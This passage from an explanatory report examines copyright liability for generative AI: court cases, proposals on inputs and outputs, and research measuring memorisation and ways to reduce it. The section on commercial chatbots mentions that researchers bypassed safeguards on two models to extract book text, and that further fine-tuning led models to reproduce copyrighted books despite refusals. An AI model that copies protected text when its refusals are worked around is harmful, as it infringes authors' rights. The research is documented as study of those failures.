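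Szpunar's demand for credible and effective measures against infringing answers closely follows the EU court's 2021 ruling on YouTube, in which the court considered whether a platform had done what a reasonably diligent operator would do about infringing uploads. Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged a risk of memorisation, and one replied that a statistical system could not completely rule it out. If no provider can promise non-infringing outputs, liability depends heavily on how good the measures have to be. Szpunar thought that Google's measures seemed appropriate.

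Google had also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use. Szpunar disagreed, because Google uses the same bots to gather pages for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher can use a robots.txt file to ask these bots to stay away, but its site may then disappear from Google's search results too. Yet he concluded that his approach leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news.

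Schrepel thinks these two passages cannot both be right. A publisher that blocks the bots risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and found no reference to the five competition authorities that have examined this market since 2020. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a Polish technology lawyer quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), is more hopeful and expects the need for fresh news to push chatbot companies into licences. That may happen for a large newspaper with exclusive reporting, but Schrepel's analysis better fits a small portal on Lake Balaton.

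The disagreement shows a limit of any rule based only on outputs. If a chatbot may repeat the facts of a story for free, a publisher can charge for those facts only by controlling access to the article, which is the input.

Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027, though the judgment need not follow the opinion. The Hungarian court will then have to apply the judgment to the chatbot's output about the dolphins.

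### The user or the provider

A rule on outputs must specify who is liable. Courts could in theory excuse both the user and the AI company, but *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* warns that this might lead to "the effective collapse of copyright". For example, a publisher could avoid liability for printing somebody else's novel by having a chatbot reproduce it first. *Regulating inputs, underestimating outcomes* criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating on training and leaving responsibility for infringing outputs unclear.

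The US Supreme Court has made it much harder to hold a company liable for what its users copy. Cox Communications, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally but kept many of them connected. Sony and other record companies sued, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

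The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily.

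The *Cox* ruling weakens one obvious way of enforcing an output rule. An author might tell a chatbot company that its model reproduces a chapter of their book on request. Before *Cox*, the company's failure to act could have supported a claim for contributory infringement. Now the author must show that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, and hardly anyone would say that a general-purpose chatbot has no substantial lawful use.

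Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator, in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September. Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney infringed directly or, failing that, was secondarily liable for its users' infringement. Under *Cox*, Midjourney has a strong defense against a claim of contributory infringement, since its users can make many pictures that don't copy anyone's work. To overcome that defense, the studios would need evidence that Midjourney encouraged infringement, and they point to images of their characters that it displayed to its customers.

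Vicarious liability, another form of secondary liability, remains possible. It applies to a company that could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it. The Supreme Court did not consider it in *Cox*, where the appeals court had already rejected it because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed. The studios may do better against Midjourney, which runs the servers that generate the images. They would still have to show that the infringement itself brought in money, for example, that people subscribed to get pictures of Darth Vader.

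Direct liability does not depend on *Cox*, but US courts generally require "volitional conduct", which roughly means that the defendant itself, not just its equipment, did the copying. In 2008 an appeals court in New York held that customers who used a remote video recorder run by the cable company Cablevision made the copies themselves, because the system automatically carried out their commands. An AI company can likewise argue that the user who writes a prompt makes any copy that results.

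The comparison fails because of where the content comes from. In a 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a copy shop, which lets customers decide what to copy on its machines, from video-on-demand services, which respond just as automatically but "choose the content". He thought that this choice could make the services directly liable. An AI company also chooses its training data, though it draws on billions of documents and usually doesn't consider them individually.

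Liability should probably also depend on the prompt. A user who pastes in a chapter and asks the chatbot to repeat it has supplied the text. But if a user asks for an Italian plumber from a video game and gets Nintendo's Mario, the system has supplied a character the user never named. Most disputes will fall between these two cases.

European courts have been more willing to hold the provider responsible. A Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in answer to simple prompts (*GEMA v OpenAI*, 2025). Another German ruling treated Google as a direct infringer over false statements in its AI Overviews because the system had written them "in its own words" (The Context, *A German court ruled Google liable for what its AI Overviews say*, 2026). A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that make users responsible for everything, because the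 EU court in the YouTube case treated such terms as only one of the circumstances to weigh.

### What an output rule would miss

Authors cannot watch every output because chatbot conversations are private, and an author who tests a few hundred prompts will see only a tiny fraction of what the model generates for others. Notice and takedown, the system for infringing uploads, already leaves much of the searching to copyright owners, but an upload is at least a file that they can find and a host can delete, whereas a chatbot may generate the same passage again for another user.

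Rao replies that the company can monitor for copying itself. It chose the training data, it sees the answers and it can pay for filters, so strict liability gives the party with the most control a reason to use it. This is partly persuasive, but the incentive still depends on someone discovering the copying. If authors discover one infringing answer in fifty and recover only the loss that answer caused, the company pays for 2% of the harm.

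Statutory damages make up some of the difference, but courts award them per work, regardless of how many times the defendant copied it. The maximum is the same whether a company directly infringed a novel in ten conversations or in a million.

Another objection is that the most worrying outputs, such as imitations of an illustrator's style or a singer's general sound, may not infringe. Rao would close part of this gap with a new right against "copy-similar" works, which trade on an artist's look and feel without copying any particular work. The artist would have to prove that the AI had trained on the artist's works and that the person who made the new work intended to pass it off as derived from the artist. A jury would then decide whether the result was imitative or original. The right would apply only to competitive harm, so a fake Taylor Swift song made for fun would be lawful but one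 that sold millions would not.

US law already has something like this for voices. In 1988 an appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that used a sound-alike. Rao's right would go much further and cover style generally, which musicians and painters have always borrowed from one another. Requiring intent would protect many of them, and a prompt such as "create a song that sounds like Taylor Swift" would be unusually good evidence of intent. But Rao's first requirement is about inputs. An artist who does not know what a model trained on may be unable to prove it, so even this proposal needs a disclosure rule.

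It would also do nothing about market dilution. If a company generates ten thousand romance novels that imitate no one in particular, they may take readers from every human romance writer, yet no single writer could show passing off. Some supporters of output-side liability would accept this as ordinary competition. Others want to pay authors from the revenue of AI products whether or not an output infringes, as *Win-Win* proposes.

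The remaining objection is that liability for outputs can fall on users who did nothing wrong. Liability for direct infringement is strict in the US, so a teacher who generates a picture for a school website may infringe the copyright in a drawing the teacher has never seen. The defence of independent creation is unlikely to help if the model trained on the drawing. A US court can reduce statutory damages to $200 a work for someone who had no reason to suspect infringement, but the teacher can still be sued. The Japanese guidance is gentler on users. It says that a work's presence in the training data is normally enough to show that the output derives from it, even if the user did not know the work. A user who was not at fault owes no damages, but a court can order the user to stop.

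Making the provider primarily liable would protect the teacher better, and some companies have accepted part of that burden by contract. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe promise to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over outputs, usually if the customer leaves the filters on and does not try to infringe. Users of free chatbots generally get no such promise.

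## Proposals that combine the two

Some judges and scholars consider both inputs and outputs. Under one approach, whether the training was lawful depends on the effect of the model's outputs. The fullest statement of this approach comes from a case that authors lost.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had originally meant to pay for books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But the company found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license a book for AI training. In spring 2023 it gave up on licensing and decided to train on pirated copies from Library Genesis.

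In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the authors suing Meta had little evidence for their argument that Llama could reproduce their text. According to Judge Vince Chhabria's opinion, Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from repeating copyrighted passages. Meta's expert then tried prompts designed to extract memorised text and never got more than 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, from any of the books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to repetition, so that model had probably retained some short passages quite well. But this expert conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria pointed out that Google Books had won its fair use case even though its search snippets could add up to 16% of a book.

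The authors also claimed that they had lost licence fees. Like Alsup, Chhabria rejected this as circular.

Chhabria thought the plaintiffs had neglected their best argument, market dilution. Someone who buys a romance novel written by a model might otherwise have bought one by a human author, even if the two books share no sentences. Meta and several law professors replied that only harm from infringing outputs should count. Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution". He also thought the copying contributed to the competition, because training on copyrighted books helps a model write better ones. On this view, training can infringe copyright because of the market harm caused by outputs that are themselves lawful.

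Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but disagreed about market harm and the pirated downloads. He called the comparison between training and teaching schoolchildren "inapt", since teaching children to write does not give a single person the means to produce countless competing works. He also judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, so the pirated source did not defeat the fair use defence as it had in *Bartz*.

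Meta won because the authors had almost no evidence of dilution. They had left it out of their complaint and later relied on an expert's brief discussion of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama itself could write such books, whether they would compete with these particular authors and how many sales they would take.

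He also asked how much of the harm came from the copying, which may be the hardest thing to prove. Suppose AI-generated romances cut a novelist's sales from 10,000 to 7,000, but romances from a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have cut them to 7,500. The copying would then account for 500 of the 3,000 lost sales. To prove this, the novelist would need evidence of how the second model would have affected sales, and usually no such model exists.

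The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria predicted that others with better evidence would often win. He added that a developer that loses would not have to stop training, because it could pay for a licence.

The main weakness of his approach is that the answer varies from book to book. He expected AI to do little damage to Agatha Christie's sales but thought it might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed to him more vulnerable to AI competition than most novels. One training run could therefore be fair use of a famous memoir and an infringement of an unknown writer's spy novel, and the developer would have to guess the result for each book before anyone had used the model.

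### Dilution in later cases

The Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was a poor test of dilution, because Ross had built a direct rival to the product it copied from. The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York are a better test. The Authors Alliance has filed a brief against the theory there, and *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 55 other outside parties that have joined the argument. The Alliance's main worry is that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepts dilution against OpenAI might later apply it to a scholar or small publisher whose copying leads to lawful competing works.

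Chhabria had tried to limit this risk. He wrote that one similar book ordinarily does too little harm to matter, whereas a language model can generate millions. This distinction is sensible but may not hold, because the fourth fair use factor already requires courts to imagine that the defendant's conduct became widespread, and much modest copying can look harmful when multiplied.

If outputs help decide whether training was lawful, a judge has to know what they are, and a chatbot may produce verbatim lyrics, mash-ups and entirely new songs. This has been a difficulty in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause Claude to output them. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*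 reports that at a daylong hearing the judge seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that AI "mash-ups" of lyrics might also be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

### Payment without permission

An author who relies on dilution still has to win a lawsuit. Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, would let developers train on anything and make them pay when they bring a product to market. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben argues that the EU's approach burdens developers too early, before they know whether a model will earn anything. Under the proposal, developers would not have to observe opt-outs, publish lists of training material or pay in advance.

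Gaps in licence records support this, because a developer that wanted to ask permission would often not know whom to ask. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which about 65% of datasets had missing, incorrect or ambiguous licence information. In LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of images, fewer than one item in a thousand came with licence details.

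In earlier articles, Senftleben proposes that companies offering generative AI pay a levy on their income from services that can replace human work, whether or not any particular output resembles an existing work. Collecting societies, which already distribute royalties for uses such as broadcasting, would receive the money, share it among authors and put some of it into funds that support new work. He justifies the levy on the ground that these systems can displace human authors only because they learned from human work. The levy would therefore address dilution without requiring proof of lost sales.

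Its weak point is how the money would be divided. If developers don't have to list their training data, nobody can tell whose work a model was trained on, and the societies would have to divide the money by some other measure, such as past sales. Most of it would then go to bestselling authors, whom Chhabria thought had the least to fear from AI. Authors who object to the use on principle would get a payment they did not want and lose the power to refuse.

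In December 2025, a committee convened by India's commerce ministry recommended a similar scheme, with a mandatory licence covering every work to which a developer has lawful access. Owners could not opt out. Once developers commercialised a system, they would pay a percentage of their revenue, set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body, run by organisations of rightsholders, would collect the money and distribute it to authors who had registered their works. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked instead for an exception with an opt-out.

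Charging a share of revenue would spare start-ups, but the government committee would have to choose the percentage without a market price to guide it, because no owner could hold out for more. The lawful-access condition keeps a rule about inputs in the scheme, so a developer that used a pirate library could still be sued.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* summarises a related conclusion that the economist Joshua Gans reached in 2024. Gans found that copyright works well for small models trained on identifiable works, because developers can negotiate with the owners. For models trained on much of the web, developers cannot feasibly negotiate in advance, and the benefits of strong copyright are uncertain. For such models, he favoured allowing the training and letting harmed rightsholders claim compensation afterwards.

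### Why property rights might pay too little

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) compares free use of training data with a rule that requires every owner's permission. In its model, a user's question has a best answer, X. Creator *i* produces content equal to X + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error. The creator can shrink the error through effort, but each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The quality of the content is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. A single AI company buys content from many creators and combines it into the most accurate estimate it can.

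Creators put too little effort into their content if the company can take it without paying. More surprisingly, they also do so when they have full property rights, even if negotiating licences is free. This happens because different people's content overlaps, which the model represents as a correlation, ρ, between their errors.

If two creators each produce content of precision *k*, the company gets *k* from one of them and 2*k*/(1 + ρ) from both, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With no correlation, the total is 2*k*, and the second creator adds as much as the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is only about 1.33*k*, so the second adds about 0.33*k*. The company can tell each creator that it already has most of what they are selling and pay each for 0.33*k*, so together they are paid for half of what the company gets.

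The company also prefers representative content, which penalises originality. Farboodi and colleagues argue that creators would respond by making their work more alike, which would eventually make AI models worse. They suggest an intermediary that coordinates the owners' decisions and divides the royalties among them. India's collecting body would be similar, except that a government committee would set the price.

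The assumptions fit some kinds of work better than others. A programmer's answer on a help forum can reasonably be treated as a more or less accurate attempt at the best answer, but a novel can't. The assumption of a single buyer also matters, because several AI companies now compete for data and an owner can sell to more than one. The result is a good reason to doubt that individual licensing would support writers of factual material, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would support novelists.

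### The innocent user

A payment scheme still leaves open who is responsible when a model copies a work that the user did not ask for. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, legal scholar Michael Goodyear imagines a student called Shane who asks Claude for love song lyrics, sets them to music and posts the song on YouTube. Neither Shane nor Anthropic chose the words, and Shane does not know that they closely resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story".

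Goodyear proposes treating the AI system as a legal person, as the law already treats companies, and making it the direct infringer. People would then be liable only for their own part in the infringement. A user or provider who encouraged the copying would be responsible, and so would a developer who learned of a specific problem and did nothing. Goodyear calls the developer's duty to act "notice and revision". After a complaint about Shane's lyrics, the developer would have to take steps to prevent similar copies in future, which suits a chatbot better than removing a single file. Goodyear prefers this approach to strict liability, which might drive small developers out of the market and could not prevent every copy.

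The proposal dates from 2024, before *Cox* ruled out contributory liability based on knowledge alone, so Congress would probably have to create the duty of notice and revision. Without that duty, the arrangement could leave Swift with nobody to collect from, because an AI system, unlike a company that infringes, has no assets.

Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, is also sympathetic to users like Shane but does not treat the system as the defendant. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) adapts the engineering practice of the clean room, in which some companies have a product written by people who have never seen the rival product, so that they cannot copy it. The equivalent for "Love Story" is a model trained on the same data with the song and everything derived from it removed. Shane is blameless because the same prompt would almost certainly not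 produce Swift's lyrics in that model. A user who pasted in the lyrics and asked for them back would not be blameless, because they would have copied the song even in the clean room.

Cohen turns this into a guarantee with two numbers, κ and β. A training method meets the guarantee if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. A user who will tolerate a one in 10,000 risk sets κ at that level and then has to be careful enough to keep their clean-room risk at or below the matching β.

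Under an earlier, seemingly simpler standard called near access-freeness, a model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely to copy a work as a "safe" model trained without it. If *k* is 10, the factor is 1,024, which still leaves a tiny probability if the safe model would almost never produce the work. But Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard and still reproduce a work word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a user can recover the text a little at a time over many prompts. A single prompt that describes only the work's unprotected ideas can also be enough to extract it.

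Developers can meet Cohen's guarantee by removing repeated copies from the dataset and using differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one item. Excerpts, translations and other derivatives count as copies. Under the resulting rule, the provider covers the user's liability if the copied work appears too often in the training data, so responsibility for an output depends on how carefully the provider prepared that data.

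The rule is attractive but would be difficult to apply to a large general model. Someone would have to decide which of billions of items derive from which works, and Cohen accepts that deduplicating on that scale is unrealistic. Famous songs appear all over the web, so for them the rule would come close to strict liability for providers. It also would not change the user's position under existing law, since Swift could still sue Shane, who would then have to claim the money back.

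The economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu also ask what would happen without the work, but they use the answer to redefine infringement. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, they propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. For example, suppose four novels sit at positions 0, 3, 7 and 10 on a line, and a model can write anything between its lowest and highest examples. Without the novel at 10, the model could reach only 7, so outputs between 7 and 10 infringe that novel. By the same reasoning, outputs between 0 and 3 infringe the novel at 0, while outputs from 3 to 7 infringe none of the novels.

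This would protect a highly original writer against imitations of their style, which copyright now allows. It would also permit a word-for-word copy of the novel at 3, because the model could have produced it from the others. Most authors would find that hard to accept. Liang and Lu show that if very unusual works are rare enough, almost every output becomes non-infringing as the training data grows. If unusual works keep appearing often enough, some outputs may continue to infringe indefinitely.

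### Where four governments stand

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and only about 3% of respondents to the government's online questionnaire supported it. In March 2026 ministers announced that they no longer had a preferred option. Commercial developers in the UK therefore still have no general exception for training.

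Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licensing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia. India's plan goes furthest towards compulsory payment, but it would need legislation.

The US government leans the other way. Cooper and colleagues note that in July 2025 President Trump expressed a clear preference for permissive copyright rules to help American companies compete with China. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House took the position that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but left the question to the courts. The executive's views do not bind judges. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, Ross cited a Justice Department statement in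 its appeal, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use. Ross still lost. Harfield counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026.

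## How much models memorise and how well copying can be prevented

Proposals to hold developers responsible for outputs assume that developers can influence those outputs. Cohen's indemnity depends on how carefully a provider prepared its data, and Advocate General Szpunar's test depends on whether the provider's measures against infringing answers were effective. Judge Alsup's finding of fair use in *Bartz* rested partly on a filter that kept copied text from users. How well such precautions work depends on how much text a model has retained, and on whether a precaution removes that text or only stops users from seeing it.

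### The odds of extracting a passage

A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that doesn't reproduce a passage on the first attempt may do so on the fortieth. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore measure extraction as a probability. They give a model the first half of a passage from its training data and calculate how likely it is to continue with the second half, word for word. They do this by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, without having to run the prompt thousands of times.

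If that probability is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A user needs n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) attempts to have a chance P of seeing the passage at least once. If p is 1% and P is 90%, n is about 230.

Hayes and colleagues describe a passage that Pythia 12B, a small open-weight model, reproduces 16.2% of the time, so fourteen attempts would give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet the standard test, which follows only the model's most likely token at each step, recorded the passage as not extractable. The most likely token matched the original for 36 tokens, but at the next step the correct token was only the second most likely.

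Even a low probability of copying matters when a product has many users. If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage each time it is given the opening, one person would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage. But if a million users each gave the model that opening once, about a thousand of them would receive the copy.

A 0.1% probability of reproducing a 50-token passage is also stronger evidence of memorisation than it sounds. A model that gave every token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). To reach 0.1%, it must give the tokens an average probability of about 87%, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable.

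### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this measure on 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. They chose half the books at random. The other half included works by the writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey*, some very popular titles and some obscure ones. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing whether the model, given 50 tokens of the text, could produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing it, then calculated how much of the book the extracted passages covered.

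To check that passages were not passing the test by chance, the researchers repeated it on Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, and on four books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Almost nothing passed except copyright notices and famous quotations. In one of the new books, none of the author's own prose had even a one-in-a-quadrillion probability of being generated.

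Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages that the researchers sampled from across Books3. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares how much of the Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim* the researchers could extract at a probability of 1% or more. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta.

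| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The developers had trained all three models on Books3, so a model does not necessarily memorise a book in its training data. Larger models generally retained more, and newer Llama models retained more than older ones of similar size. Training choices seem to matter too, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%.

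The percentages also depend on how much preceding text the test supplies. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens instead of 50. Given only the first few words of a Harry Potter novel, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book, which Cooper and colleagues call an extreme case.

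These results undermine the usual accounts of both sides. A model that retains less than 1% of *Sandman Slim* is not a giant copying machine. But defendants' description of what models contain as "statistical correlations" is incomplete, because a model can recite a 300-page novel. The results also cast doubt on part of the record in *Kadrey*, where the plaintiffs' own expert conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of their books. That was true of *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff.

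### Memorised but out of reach

Much of what a model has memorised would never appear in its output in practice. To test whether reproduced text was memorised, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the model predicts comparable text that it cannot have seen. If the model reproduces the unseen text just as often, reproducing its training text is not evidence of memorisation. For instance, any capable chatbot will repeat a sentence that the user has just typed, whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

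The first test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from articles written later. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could only have guessed, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A matching ten-token phrase would therefore give an author much weaker evidence of memorisation in court than a matching paragraph.

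For books, the researchers paired each title with a recent one by the same author that the model had not seen. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for example, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage in the unseen book became the threshold for memorisation in the older one. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and nearly a third of Coates's book.

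A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is memorised in the sense that the model assigns it a far higher probability than similar new prose. But extracting it at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if someone could extract it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if a few changed tokens are allowed.

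### Commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and add filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, using 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. It counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

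In the best run for each model, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A direct request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. Harry Potter was again unusual, as most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers failed to extract *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel, from any of the four models.

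A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok was about 3,700. The team warns against using the figures to rank the companies, because it adjusted its settings separately for each model and reported the most successful runs. The results are more than a year old and show only that the safeguards of that period could fail badly.

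The cost of extracting a book matters to the legal argument about market harm. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. Few people would pay $120 for a slightly faulty copy of a novel they can buy second-hand for a few dollars, and Cooper and colleagues remark in the book study that there are easier ways to pirate a book. At $2.44, cost is a weaker reason to doubt market harm, though the reader would still have to want the book in this form.

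A model's refusal to continue a text does not show that it hasn't memorised the rest. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of Harry Potter's first chapter, but a more intensive search recovered further passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that additional training on other fiction led three commercial models to reproduce as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That figure needs care because it counts any match of five or more words, and most of the matched text came in runs of fewer than ten. Longer runs are stronger evidence of memorisation, and passages of over 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

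### Removing duplicates

The simplest way to reduce memorisation is to show the model each passage fewer times. Software searches the dataset for any run of, say, 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. To find near-duplicates, it breaks two passages into overlapping five-token pieces and compares their sets of pieces. If the passages contain 100 distinct pieces between them and share 85, their similarity is 0.85. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) treats passages with a similarity of 0.8 or more as near-duplicates.

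There is strong evidence that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* reports that repetition accounted for most of what the models had memorised in two of its datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of emails from the energy company Enron.

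*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that, during successive rounds of training, some models memorised email addresses after seeing other text that contained the same names. To test whether this text was the cause, the experimenters removed it and repeated the training. The models then memorised only 10 of the 177 addresses they had previously memorised this way.

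Deduplication also places little burden on developers. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), it speeds up training and tends to improve the finished model, so it has become standard practice. The main burden is finding the duplicates, and developers have sometimes deduplicated only the messiest parts of a dataset because comparing every item with every other took too much computing.

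Removing exact duplicates from training data can miss near-duplicates, which also contribute to memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) invented 100-token sequences, inserted ten copies of each into public-domain books and trained a small model on them. They then measured how reliably the model's predictions distinguished sequences it had seen from ones it had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. When nine of the ten copies each differed from the original in four tokens, the score was 0.87. With about a third of the tokens changed, it was 0.68.

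A search for identical runs of 50 tokens can miss a copy with just four well-spaced changes. In The Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. The experiment measured whether the model recognised a sequence, which is easier than reciting it, so the scores do not translate into rates of extraction. But they help explain why famous books are so hard to protect. A developer who deletes every duplicate of a Harry Potter file may still have other editions and thousands of web pages that quote the book.

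### Goldfish loss

A developer can also change what the model learns from each copy instead of removing copies. In normal training, the software scores the model's prediction for every token and adjusts the weights to improve it. With "goldfish loss", the software leaves some tokens out of the score. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for the words that follow, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and after a wrong guess the rest of the output tends to diverge from the original.

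The gaps have to fall in the same places in every copy of a passage, because if the software skipped different tokens each time, the model would eventually learn them all. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) uses the preceding words to determine which tokens to skip, so identical passages get identical gaps. A lightly edited copy may get different gaps, so near-duplicates could be a problem here as well.

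Suppose the software skips every third token. The model has memorised the other tokens well enough to get each right 99% of the time, and it guesses the skipped ones correctly half the time. Its chance of reciting 60 tokens exactly is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.5²⁰, which is less than one in a million. If it had memorised all 60, the chance would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

Experiments show that goldfish loss reduces exact copying. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports on models that saw the same public-domain books up to 128 times and were then asked to continue them for 500 tokens. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap with the original, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Skipping 2% of tokens left their performance on other tasks about the same. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a heavier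 version of goldfish loss, used on models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, reduced exact copying to roughly the level found for text the models had not been trained on in the experiment.

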